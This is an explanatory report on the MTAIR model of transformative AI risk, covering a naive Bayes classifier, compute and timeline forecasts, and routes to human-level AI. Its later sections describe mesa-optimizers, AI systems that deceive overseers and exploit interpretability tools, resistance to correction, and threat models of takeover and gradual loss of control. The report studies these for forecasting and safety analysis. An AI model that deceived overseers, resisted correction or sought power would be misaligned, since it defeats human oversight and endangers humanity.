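The upper limit and the external obstacles depend mainly on general priors. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that nobody can increase a mind's intelligence indefinitely by changing the brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and particular problems. He compared it to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Ben Garfinkel argued more modestly that progress in computer hardware takes many different tasks, including building factories and obtaining materials, so there is no single task called "do science" to speed up. The obstacle need not be physical, because if a simulated brain ran a million times faster than a human one, every ordinary computer would seem a million times slower to it.

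Chollet's view also affects the upper limit. If minds cannot be compared on a general scale, the map treats a limit near the human level as effectively true. This is slightly strange, since without such a scale it is unclear what "near the human level" would mean. But it makes practical sense because both views count against an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve their own intelligence faster and faster.

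The model uses the classifier only for the two questions about difficulty. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the classifier's results and the other outputs feed into the modules on whether AI ability jumps and how quickly it rises afterwards.

### The classifier step by step

A classifier assigns a case to a category based on its features. The tutorial *Bayes' rule* gives the example of an email containing the words "buy" and "rationality". The classifier starts with the odds of each kind of email, then adjusts them for each word according to how common the word is in each kind. The result is a 75% probability that the email is about business.

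MTAIR's two categories are possible worlds, one where further gains in intelligence are easy and one where they are hard. The features are claims about the five areas, such as "the human neocortex is uniform". Each claim is more likely to be true in one world than in the other.

A user begins with the prior odds, which are the probability of "easy" divided by the probability of "hard" before considering any analogy. Even odds are 1 to 1. For each claim, the user then estimates how probable it would be in an easy world and how probable in a hard world. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the claim, if true, favours "easy". The classifier multiplies everything together:

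posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

where LRᵢ = P(claim i | easy) / P(claim i | hard).

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 favours "hard". The user converts the final odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 become 3/4, or 75%. If a claim is false, the classifier uses the probabilities that it is false in each world. For example, a claim with probability 0.6 in an easy world and 0.3 in a hard one has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 if it is true and 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 if it is false.

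The team chose this method because it separates whether a claim is true from how much it matters for HLMI. People often know much more about the first. Specialists can investigate whether intelligence accelerated during human evolution but may have little idea what that implies for machines. One difference is that language evolved very late in the human line, whereas developers train AI systems on language from early on. A user who thinks this makes evolution a poor guide can move the likelihood ratio for the evolutionary evidence towards 1 without disputing any claim about hominins.

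The neocortex shows why it is useful to separate the probability that a claim about the brain is true from what the claim would imply about machines. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea that one learning algorithm explains intelligence to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found a similar layered structure throughout the cortex. *Thinking Required* (2015) also cites an experiment in which researchers rewired ferrets' brains so that the auditory part received visual signals and learned to interpret them. As evidence against uniformity, the team noted that different regions have different functions and sit in about the same place in everyone. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) adds that gene activity differs systematically between regions, and describes the neocortex as variations on common themes instead of one sheet repeated at different scales. This newer evidence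 is a reason to lower the probability that the neocortex is uniform, but not, by itself, a reason to change what uniformity would imply about machines.

### Counting the same fact twice

The method is "naive" because it assumes that the claims are independent once the user knows whether the world is easy or hard. Learning that the neocortex is uniform, for example, should then not change the probability of any other claim on the list.

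Here is an invented example. A user starts from even odds and accepts three claims:

| Claim | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "easy" so far |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence accelerated during human evolution | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Cortical neuron count strongly predicts intelligence | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| General AI methods that use more computing power win | 1.5 | 6 to 1 |

Odds of 6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 86%. But suppose the user believes the first two claims for the same reason, namely that the human brain is an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain. If the two claims are one piece of evidence, the factor of 2 should be counted only once, which makes the odds 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

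Because most overlaps are partial, the user should ask how probable the neuron claim is in each world *given that the evolution claim is true*, and take the ratio of the two probabilities. If the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, the final odds are 2 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 4.2 to 1, or 81%. The error from ignoring overlap grows with the number of claims. Five independent claims, each with a ratio of 2, would give 32 to 1, or 97%, but if all five restated one fact, the correct answer would be 2 to 1, or 67%.

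Users of naive Bayes have long accepted some error of this kind. *Bayes' rule* describes the method's results as usually wrong in quantity but often right in direction. The error can be large. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) reports that naive Bayes has an error rate of almost 20% on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, compared with 0.21% for a deep learning model. Neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar brightness, so they are far from independent. A spam filter that overstates its confidence may still put an email in the right folder, but MTAIR needs the probability to be accurate because later parts of the map calculate with it.

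The arguments from machine learning and from the history of AI probably overlap the most. Machine learning is a large part of that history, and its recent successes are among the best examples of the bitter lesson. Someone who accepts both arguments because large neural networks keep improving has only one reason for accepting them. The chess example is more independent because its early successes came from search rather than learning.

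Evolution and the brain also overlap, since evolution produced the brain. In the comments, a team member said they had left out one crux, which is whether the human brain is a scaled-up version of a more generic mammalian or primate brain. A reader thought this was plausible for the senses and emotions but doubted it for language and mathematics. If the scaling idea is true, it helps explain both the rapid rise of hominin intelligence and the importance of neuron count.

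The arguments from human culture and evolution give different explanations for the same fact, that humans can do far more than other primates. The more of humanity's success someone attributes to the scientific method and other shared knowledge, the less reason they have to think human brains improved quickly. Because both arguments rely on the same fact, multiplying their ratios can give it too much weight. Culture has the least in common with machine learning, because the difficulty of human communication has little to do with neural networks.

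A shared theory links machine learning and the brain more than shared facts do. The team suggested that if the brain runs a simple algorithm, it may be similar to one that machine learning already uses. Evidence for this idea would make claims in both areas more likely. *The Giant Hippocampus* connects the two areas in the opposite direction, using differences between brain regions to argue that scaling up one kind of network has limits. A reader who used that argument to lower the probability of both the neocortex claim and the machine learning claim would count some of the same neuroscience twice.

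Yudkowsky supplied arguments from evolution, machine learning, culture and the brain, and most of them favour the view that improvement is easy. These arguments may rest on different facts, but a writer who already holds a view tends to look for analogies that support it, so a reader who treated his arguments as a random sample of the evidence would probably become too confident.

A modeller could reduce these problems by grouping related claims. For example, "a simple general algorithm is enough for intelligence" could become a node between the difficulty question and the claims about the brain and machine learning. Those claims would then affect the answer mainly by changing that node's probability. The model would need more numbers, and somebody would have to decide how the groups fit together.

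### When an expert gives a different probability

The split between truth and relevance creates a second difficulty, because the classifier's other inputs already imply a probability for each claim. Suppose again that a claim has probability 0.6 in an easy world and 0.3 in a hard one. With even odds between the two worlds, the probability of the claim is:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

If a neuroscientist then gives the claim a probability of 0.7, a user can't simply enter this number beside the others, because it is inconsistent with them. Changing the prior odds doesn't help, because the claim would have a probability of only 0.6 even if the user were certain that the world is easy. Either the conditional probabilities are wrong, or the neuroscientist knows something that the other numbers don't reflect.

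If the expert does have new evidence, a user can apply a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It is for cases where evidence makes a claim more or less probable without settling it. The user first works out the probability of "easy" if the claim is true and if it is false:

P(easy | true) = (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.45 = 0.67

P(easy | false) = (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.55 = 0.36

The user then averages these answers, giving them the expert's weights:

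0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.58

The expert's opinion therefore raises the probability of "easy" from 0.50 to about 0.58. If the user had treated the claim as true, the probability would have risen to 0.67.

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the new evidence bears on the difficulty of improving intelligence only through the claim. This assumption is reasonable if the neuroscientist's 0.7 comes from studying slices of cortex. It fails if the 0.7 comes partly from the success of large neural networks, because that success also appears in the machine learning area.

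Matching the expert's probabilities is also harder with several claims. Suppose the expert gives 0.7 to a second claim with the same conditional probabilities. Applying the rule again raises "easy" to about 0.64, but it also raises the original claim from 0.70 to about 0.72, because the two claims tend to be true together. To match both of the expert's numbers, the user has to keep applying the rule to each claim in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

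The team described the probability of each claim and its relevance as separate inputs, but its 2021 explanation of the classifier gives no rule for reconciling them. Monte Carlo simulation could reconcile them for a single claim. If the software made the claim true in 70% of runs, and applied the ratio for a true claim in those runs and the ratio for a false claim in the rest, the average result would be 0.58, as under Jeffrey's rule.

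### Arrows from evidence to conclusion

In MTAIR's diagram, arrows run from the five areas to the classifier and then to the conclusion about difficulty. The arrows in a naive Bayes classifier normally run in the opposite direction. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* writes the classifier as the probability of a cause multiplied by the probability of each effect given that cause, which corresponds to arrows from one cause to many effects. Drawn this way, MTAIR's diagram would have an arrow from "easy" to every claim.

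The team's version follows its general rule that arrows point in the direction of inference. Neither version is causal. With a single claim, a modeller can point the arrow either way, as with the date of HLMI and the number of breakthroughs.

The direction of the arrows matters when there are two or more claims. In the usual drawing, the claims are related because they share a cause. With the numbers used above, learning that one claim is true raises the probability of "easy" to 0.67, which raises the probability of another claim of the same kind from 0.45 to 0.50. If MTAIR's drawing were a Bayesian network, two claims with separate arrows into the conclusion and no shared inputs would be unrelated, so learning that one is true would leave the other at 0.45. A simulation that sampled each claim separately would make the same assumption, even if it then used naive Bayes to calculate the conclusion.

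A reader who knows that the team used naive Bayes can work out which assumption the classifier makes, but would expect a different one from the arrows alone.

### Steven Byrnes and the machine learning node

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned the node "ML exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" and suggested replacing it with two questions. Is there one big insight, or a handful but not 10,000, that leads to HLMI and beyond? If so, has it happened yet? A "yes" to the first question is a reason to expect a fast takeoff, whatever the answer to the second. Byrnes leaned towards thinking the insight is still to come. If it is, he said, relying on current methods is like climbing taller trees to reach the moon.

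In terms of the classifier, Byrnes's objection is about relevance. Suppose, as an invented example, that in an easy world machine learning looks easy to improve with probability 0.9 if researchers have found the big insight and 0.2 if they have not. In a hard world, the probability is 0.2. Someone who thinks researchers in an easy world have a 50% chance of having found the insight should give the claim a probability of 0.55 there. If they then decide that machine learning is not easy to improve, that answer has probability 0.45 in an easy world and 0.8 in a hard one. The ratio is 0.56, so the probability of an easy world falls from 50% to 36%. Someone with a view closer to Byrnes's, giving a 10% chance that researchers already have the insight, would get a ratio of 0.73 / 0.8 = 0.91, and the probability of an easy world would fall only to 48%.

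So the classifier can represent Byrnes's view, but only if users can change the likelihood ratios as well as the probabilities of the claims. The team mostly agreed with him but defended the broader node, since improvement could be easy for reasons other than a great insight. Byrnes still wanted the node's name to specify whether "ML" meant today's algorithms, those used in HLMI, or all of them. That seems right, since each meaning requires different evidence.

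Another commenter disputed what the GPT-3 example was evidence for. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, and expected many projects to build complex systems by trading parts. The commenter took Yudkowsky to be arguing that fairly simple code could learn many skills. The team agreed, and said that if HLMI also starts as a simple model that gains abilities from data, improvements should be easy. But the module's general priors also include the question of whether minds consist of specialised parts, so GPT-3 could influence the result in both ways.

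How recent progress affects the node depends on what counts as an easy improvement. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argued that progress in machine learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy. It attributed the gains at the time largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, and said that any improvement in the algorithms themselves had taken hard work. A supporter of the bitter lesson could accept this and still call it evidence for easy improvement, because adding data and computing power was enough to produce the gains.

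GPT-3's successors are far more capable than GPT-3, which makes it harder to argue that the methods used in 2021 were about to stop improving. *The Giant Hippocampus* accepts that larger scale brings real gains, but argues that these gains do not prove that one architecture can take on every function by growing. It also argues that in "mixture of experts" networks, which use different groups of parameters for different inputs, the groups specialise but do not differ in structure the way brain regions do. Developers have also spent much more on computing power and research since GPT-3, so the gains are stronger evidence that machine learning can improve a great deal than that each improvement is easy.

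## How does the model trace events from computing power to catastrophe?

MTAIR's main chain of events also begins with developers' spending on computing power. It leads from chips and budgets to HLMI, then through the growth that follows to several kinds of catastrophe. Most of its nodes represent things in the world, but at several points the chain also includes evidence and arguments.

### Computing power

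The Hardware Progression module calculates how much computing power a project can buy by dividing its budget by the price of computing power, both of which change from year to year. Computing power per dollar grows at one rate while manufacturers can keep packing more transistors onto flat silicon chips, and at another once they can't. Both rates and the year of the change are uncertain inputs. Some forecasters think new kinds of chip will keep up the earlier pace, while others expect growth to nearly stop. In each year after the change, growth has some chance of ending. Growth also has a physical limit because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, though engineers might get past this limit with computers that erase almost nothing.

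The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021. It follows the steep trend in AI spending for an uncertain number of years and then grows with the world economy. A race between companies would raise the budget to the share of world output that technology firms spend on research. A large government project would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in line with the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

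The map has no loops, so it leaves out some effects that the team thought worth considering. AI could raise GDP before HLMI arrives, which would raise budgets, and heavy spending on chips could change their price. MTAIR borrowed heavily from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, known as Bio Anchors, which also compares the computing power available with the amount required. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Tom Davidson's 2023 update to that report added a loop in which AI could speed up its own development, and the median date for human-level AI moved from 2053 to 2043.

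### Checking the hardware nodes in 2026

These are the easiest nodes in the map to check. The team left the growth rates open, but Cotra had assumed that the price of computing power would halve about every 2.5 years, which means about 32% more computing power per dollar each year. A critic thought this too optimistic in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, but so far Cotra's assumption looks too cautious. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI that was updated in November 2026, puts growth in computing power per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. This is evidence about the current rate, but it provides hardly any evidence about the rate in the second stage.

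According to the same dashboard, the cost of training the leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power used to train them is rising 5-fold. The module's division roughly reproduces the 5-fold figure, giving 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2.

The budget node is harder to update because it isn't clear what counts as a project. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Clawdbytes' summary of that article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026), equates this with 3% of US GDP, three times the share that the team expected from a government crash programme. But this is the whole industry's spending, and some of it goes on power contracts and capacity for later years, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. Individual companies spend much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users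 explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing power in 2026, which is about 0.15% of US GDP. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Even these sums cover much more than training one model. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run has cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A user who enters OpenAI's whole budget instead of the cost of one run therefore raises the available computing power roughly a hundredfold, which equals almost four years of growth at 3.5-fold a year.

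New evidence also suggests that chip production could limit how long the spending trend lasts. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing power used to train leading models. The leading companies have outgrown the industry partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. Money looks like a less immediate limit, at least for Anthropic, the case study in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

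### Seven routes to HLMI

The next module, AI Progression & Requirements, compares the available computing power with what HLMI would need. The team modelled seven routes to HLMI. Most need both hardware and software, so the model joins these with an AND, and the route succeeds on the date when the later of the two is ready. The model joins the routes with an OR, so HLMI arrives on the date when the first route succeeds.

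| Route | Hardware requirement | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Evolutionary anchor | An environment or dataset that selects for general intelligence |
| Current deep learning with ordinary improvements | Weighted mix of five anchors, reduced by algorithmic progress | Enough data of the right kind |
| Hybrid of statistical and symbolic AI | Deep learning requirement, adjusted up or down | Symbolic methods and suitable data |
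| Cognitive science | Human lifetime anchor | Understanding of how the human mind works |
| Whole brain emulation | Cost of simulating a brain in enough detail | Brain scans, neuroscience, a model body, and legal and social acceptance |
| Neuromorphic AI, which copies low-level brain processes | Human lifetime anchor | Neuroscience of those processes |
| Other methods | None specified | Somebody invents a new method and it works |

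For the last row, the team counted about six methods in the 65 years since AI research began in 1956, which suggests a 9% chance of a new one each year. When a reader suggested training a neural network to imitate recordings of brain activity, an approach that falls between two routes, a team member classified the idea as "other methods" and admitted that the model didn't handle such cases well.

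An "anchor" is an estimate of the computation needed to train HLMI. Four of the model's five anchors come from Cotra. The human lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 86 billion neurons by the computation each performs in a year and by the 18 years it takes to grow up. It then raises the result by some factor, because evolution has already prepared a newborn's brain for learning. Two other anchors estimate the computation needed to train a neural network, one with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes, the other with about as much computing power as the brain. Another extrapolates from how deep learning's test results improve with more computing power.

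The evolutionary anchor is the most elaborate:

anchor = (computation in brains + computation to simulate the environment) × luck / speed-up

The first bracket covers every nervous system from the first neurons to humans, plus their surroundings. The speed-up reflects what engineers could do better than nature, such as choosing the population size or replacing a whole animal life with a short test of intelligence. The luck factor allows for the possibility that evolution on Earth was unusually fast. Nobody can measure this luck from Earth's history alone, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

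Computing records can partly test the human lifetime anchor. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 6 × 10²³ in eighteen years. The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, more than 800 times as many, and did not produce HLMI. Anyone who still favours this anchor has to believe either that the factor for evolution's contribution is very large or that the necessary software is still missing.

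For three of the anchors, the computing power needed for training also depends on how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. If the experience needed grows in proportion to the length of the tasks, an AI that can plan for years will take enormously more computing power to train than one that plans for minutes. The team was unsure whether it does grow that way. A 1,000-page book may take a hundred times as long to write as a 10-page book, but learning to write it presumably doesn't take a hundred times as much training. The map has a node for this question, but the team had not decided how the model should handle the case where the growth isn't proportional.

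### Why the growth rates matter more than the anchors

For the deep learning route, algorithmic progress lowers the computing power required. The map projects this progress from past trends and assumes it is faster if developers are racing or if earlier AI systems help with the research. Cotra had estimated the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper on image recognition. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 check by John Crox, who found from Epoch AI's data that algorithms had become about 3 times as efficient each year, not 1.3 times as Cotra expected. Together with faster growth in computing power, this made "effective compute" grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

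The difference is large because growth compounds. If HLMI needs 10¹² times more effective compute than a model had at the start, reaching that level takes 22 years at 3.6-fold yearly growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Making the requirement ten times larger adds less than two years at the slower rate and about one at the faster. A mistake about yearly progress caused more of the forecast's error than the comparisons of AI with evolution or the genome, which people argued about a great deal. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures gave a date of 2030.

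MTAIR could have accommodated this correction, since it planned to treat such inputs as uncertain, and a user could have changed the trend in algorithms without changing the rest of the map. But the correction does not apply equally to all routes. For example, algorithmic progress cannot improve brain scanners unless AI helps to design them.

### Biases from AND and OR

The team warned of two opposite biases in how the model combines estimated dates. Across routes, the model uses the earliest date, which tends to be one estimated too early. Within each route, the AND means the model uses the date of the last requirement to be met, which will often be one estimated too late. The team did not correct for either bias and was unsure which was larger.

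An invented example shows that the number of routes matters. Suppose every hardware and software requirement will be met in 2050, but each estimate is independently ten years too early or too late, with equal chances. A route with two requirements then has an estimated date of 2060 three times out of four, and 2040 otherwise, for an average of 2055. With two such routes, the earliest date averages 2051, so the biases nearly cancel. With seven, it averages 2043, because at least one route very likely has two early errors.

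The real errors are far from independent. For instance, if the team overestimated the future supply of computing power, the model would predict too early a date for every route that needs a lot of it, and more routes would add little to the bias. Routes that are decades behind the others also rarely affect the earliest date. So the OR probably has less effect than in the example, but a shared mistake would shift the whole forecast.

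### Forecasts that bypass the routes

MTAIR also estimated the date without following any technical path, and this is where judgments about evidence first take a central part in the chain. One estimate compares HLMI with other great developments, in a simplified version of a method by Davidson. As a rough example, the team took three ambitious projects: nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. Two succeeded in about 88 years of combined effort, or 2.3% a year. The longer people pursue HLMI without success, the harder it probably is, so the chance declines:

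P = 1 / (Y + m)

Here Y is the number of years since the pursuit began, and m is the expected wait implied by the base rate, which is 1/0.023, or 44 years. Counting from 1956, the chance for 2022 is 1/(66 + 44) = 0.9%. A comparison with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions gives about 0.3%.

The formula doesn't account for any AI progress short of HLMI. For 2027, it gives 1/(71 + 44) = 0.87%, slightly less than for 2022, despite five years of rapid progress. The cumulative chance of HLMI reaches 50% in about 2130. The team planned a second version that counts doublings of computing power instead of years, for users who think hardware is the main driver of algorithmic progress. A hypothetical 2% chance per doubling would be about 4.5% a year if computing power doubled every 5.2 months, the recent pace for training compute. This version would depend less on the history of nuclear energy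 and more on a disputed claim about what drives AI research.

The remaining method extends trends in AI itself, either in the share of work that machines can do or in the progress of AI's subfields towards human level. Using subfields requires choosing how many must reach human level before HLMI counts as achieved. If all of them must, the date depends on the forecasts of the most pessimistic specialists, but if half are enough, the model could date HLMI to a time when machines still fall short in the other half.

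The map combines the probabilities from these methods rather than averaging their dates. The team weighted each method using evidence about how well different methods have predicted other technologies. Suppose the technical routes point to 2035 and the historical comparison to 2130, with equal weight. Half of the simulated runs would then have HLMI around 2035 and half around 2130, whereas averaging the dates would give about 2083, which is far from both estimates. Keeping both possibilities is better because safety researchers with nine years to work are in a very different position from those with a century. The methods share inputs, including future computing power, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies.

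The model can then optionally lower the probability of very early dates if AI is causing little disruption. Suppose a user gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, then observes little disruption. If the probability of little disruption is 0.3 when HLMI is within five years and 0.9 when it isn't, the 20% falls to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 8%. A user who expects AI to advance by sudden jumps might replace the 0.3 with 0.7, which would lower the 20% only to 16%. Either way, the correction has to use the current level of disruption, not the level seen in 2021.

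### Takeoff

After HLMI arrives, the next steps in the model are how suddenly its abilities rise and how fast the economy grows. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* distinguishes a jump in ability around HLMI from an intelligence explosion, which may come later. A jump *to* HLMI is possible if a system is nearly useless until the last requirement is met. Brain emulation is the clearest case, since 99% of an emulated brain would presumably have far less than 99% of a brain's abilities. A jump *from* HLMI could happen if developers have enough spare hardware to run many copies of the first system or run it very fast. The team didn't treat spare hardware as sufficient, because developers might gradually use it up before HLMI arrives.

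The model joins a software path and a hardware path to an intelligence explosion with an OR, so either is enough. The software path has three conditions: gains in intelligence do not become steeply harder, no limit lies just above the human level, and a shortage of intelligence is what holds progress back. The argument by analogy is used to assess these conditions, so evidence about brains and evolution helps determine whether an intelligence explosion occurs in the model. On the hardware path, HLMI systems design better chips, which run more HLMI systems, which design still better chips. This requires that chip research speeds up with the number of researchers, does not become steeply harder and has plenty of room left for improvement. The team acknowledged in its notes that the software and hardware loops might each run out alone but keep going together, and that the map had no node for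 this.

In the model, an explosion makes the economy double in less and less time until it reaches physical limits. Without an explosion, growth settles at a new steady rate. The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions alone would suggest a doubling time of days to weeks, which the model adjusts for how hard intelligence is to improve. Robin Hanson expects no explosion, with doublings in weeks to months. Christiano expects an explosion but no jump at HLMI, with the economy doubling over about a year on the way. The team admitted that slow politics and regulation might lengthen these times and that the module needed more detail.

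Takeoff also affects who has HLMI. A sudden jump favours a single leader, because one project will make it first. Secrecy and high fixed costs help keep that project ahead, while easy imitation lets others catch up.

### Learned optimisation

Whether HLMI will do what its makers want depends in part on the mesa-optimization module, which follows Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. For HLMI to fail in this way, four things must all be true:

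- it contains a mesa-optimizer, a learned algorithm that pursues an objective;
- this objective matches the intended one in training but not everywhere else;
- the mismatch is serious enough to be unsafe;
- nobody stops the system before deployment.

Each probability must be estimated given that the earlier conditions are met. With invented values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the chance of failure is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 19%. The second value is high because the team thought some mismatch was much more likely than a perfect match, and had seen little debate about this.

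The last condition, that overseers fail to stop an unsafe system, negates an AND. Overseers stop the system only if they notice the danger and then coordinate, so they fail if they miss either step. If they notice with probability 0.5 and, having noticed, coordinate with probability 0.6, they succeed with probability 0.3 and fail with probability 0.7, the figure used above.

Deception affects the last two conditions, because a deceptive system is more dangerous and, as *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* points out, harder to catch. A user who bases the estimated chance of detection on systems in general will therefore be too optimistic, because unsafe systems are more often deceptive. Tools for inspecting a network's inner workings might help, but the team allowed that they could make things worse if a deceptive system learns to exploit their weaknesses.

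The chance of deception depends on which kinds of systems training produces and which it preserves. A deceptive system has to care about what happens after the current round of training and understand that it will escape correction later. A corrigible system needs an accurate way to refer to what its developers want, and enough doubt about its own understanding to accept correction. The team reported the claim that training leads to deception more easily than to corrigibility, but thought this might depend on the objective and the training method.

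The model uses two more classifiers here, like the one for the difficulty of improving intelligence. They use evidence from machine learning, firms and human evolution to estimate whether mesa-optimizers will appear and whether their objectives will differ from the intended ones. Part of this evidence was disputed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves, which might show that search helps a system to generalise, but it was unclear how much the search added compared with making the network larger.

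### Misaligned HLMI

A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective makes HLMI more likely to resist correction. The chain then reaches the node "Misaligned HLMI", which requires that HLMI exists, that people have not aligned it in advance, and that they cannot correct it as they go. Safety research affects the last two conditions.

People may correct course by catching and fixing dangerous behaviour, or AI systems close to HLMI may help by advancing safety research faster than they advance AI's abilities. People might still stop a system that resists correction, but they are less likely to succeed if it hides what it is doing or if progress is very fast. A faster takeoff therefore leaves less time for repairs, and its speed later helps determine whether one project can overpower the rest.

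### Decisive strategic advantage

In the map, a "project" is the group behind an HLMI, such as a company team, a state laboratory, an army or a rogue actor. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a project must first get past the "governing systems" that might stop it, which include governments, laws and other HLMI projects. It could then gain the advantage if it has no rivals yet, if it pulls ahead of its rivals, or if several HLMI systems form a coalition.

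The size of the lead this requires is very uncertain. Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without first owning half its economy, and Napoleon built up his Grande Armée while conquering Europe. If HLMI could manipulate people as well as that, a modest lead might be enough. The team therefore used an economic takeover as an upper bound on the lead required. A project that produces more than half of the world's output has more or less taken over already, even without attacking anyone.

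Suppose a project starts with a share *s* of world output, and its output grows faster than everyone else's by a constant rate *d*. The ratio between the project and the rest of the world starts at s/(1 − s) and grows by a factor of e^(dt) in *t* years. The project reaches half when this ratio is 1:

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / d

With *s* = 0.1% and *d* = 1 per year, the project takes ln(999) = 6.9 years to reach half. The model compares this time with the project's lead over its rivals. If the lead is two years, rivals will have their own HLMI long before the project reaches half, and the economic route fails. To succeed in two years, the project would need a *d* of about 3.5, which means multiplying its size relative to the rest of the world by more than 30 each year.

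The starting size matters much less than the growth rate. A project that starts ten times as large, with 1% of world output, still needs 4.6 years at d = 1, while tripling the smaller project's growth rate cuts its time to 2.3 years. As a rough guide to present sizes, Anthropic spends a little under 0.04% of world GDP on computing power. If its output were the same share of world output, it would need about eight years at d = 1.

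As a shortcut, the team suggested assuming, "naively", that the project grows about as fast as the whole economy does after HLMI. This makes *d* easy to get wrong, because *d* is the difference between the project's growth rate and everyone else's. If other firms rent the same systems and grow at the same pace, *d* is zero and the project never reaches half, however fast the economy grows. The constant rate also doesn't fit an intelligence explosion, in which growth keeps speeding up.

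A project that can take over causes a catastrophe only if it chooses to take over and its aims are bad for humanity. It may choose to because HLMI seeks influence for itself, or because an obedient HLMI follows its owners' orders. Its aims may be bad because HLMI is misaligned or because the owners are. Unlike the 2019 diagram, the map therefore includes at least one kind of deliberate misuse.

The node for influence-seeking draws on several claims about how HLMI will behave. The map separates the general strength of the instrumental convergence thesis from how well HLMI fits its conditions, so a person could accept that most goal-directed agents would want power and still deny that HLMI will be such an agent. A single node covers analogies with organisms, companies and states, all of which seek influence to varying degrees. This is thin support for an answer so close to the end of the chain,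 and the team described it as very simplified. The module on whether HLMI will be an agent was unfinished.

Multiplying the probability that a system seeks influence by the probability that it is misaligned would give too low an estimate of both happening. A deceptive system is more likely to do the first and be the second, so the two tend to occur together. If each has a probability of 30%, multiplying gives 9%, but the answer would be 30% if they always occurred together. The map accounts for some of this with arrows that lead from the mesa-optimization module to both nodes, directly or through intermediate steps.

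### Gradual loss of control

The other end states apply only when no project or coalition gains a decisive advantage. In a "slow-rolling catastrophe", many misaligned systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and society drifts permanently away from what people actually want. In a "correlated automation failure", misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans. Both require an economy that depends on AI, since people could otherwise switch the systems off or recover from a collapse. Faster growth and a strong incentive to take humans out of decisions both make this dependence more likely.

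In "Extreme Moloch", the systems do what their users ask, but competition between the users destroys most of what they value. This can happen without misalignment or dependence. Reducing the chance of misalignment to zero would therefore still leave this risk, along with the risk that somebody takes over with an obedient HLMI.

The model's end states are points of no return, situations from which existential catastrophe is very likely. The team did not model the catastrophes themselves because the events after these points could vary too much to trace. For a takeover, the team assumed that a project with a decisive advantage and sufficiently bad aims will cause the catastrophe. The final probabilities are therefore the chances of reaching a point of no return, and someone who thinks humanity might still recover would have to lower them by hand.

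The team also said that the logic of these last modules was more binary than it thought justified. The map doesn't allow for a temporary loss of control, or for a world in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. Leaving out the mixed world is a serious omission, because other parts of the map include many competing HLMI systems as a real possibility. Aligned systems might help people contain the misaligned ones, or might lose to them because they accept more restrictions. Either outcome would change the risk, but a single "Misaligned HLMI" node can't represent it.

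## How did the project gather expert judgment?

The map needs many numbers that only people can supply, such as the year when progress in silicon chips slows or the chance that overseers catch a deceptive system. The MTAIR team planned in some detail how to collect these judgments systematically, a process known as expert elicitation, but seems never to have carried out the plan with anyone outside the team. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* mentions "engagement with experts", which probably refers to conversations and to comments like those from Steven Byrnes. The team thought that asking for comments on its posts was one of the most useful ways to get feedback.

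### The textbook procedure

In the standard procedure, experts first correct a draft graph and then give a probability distribution for each uncertain node. The modellers average the distributions for each node and run a Monte Carlo simulation on the averages to produce a forecast. Manheim thought this procedure would work in a field without disputes about structure.

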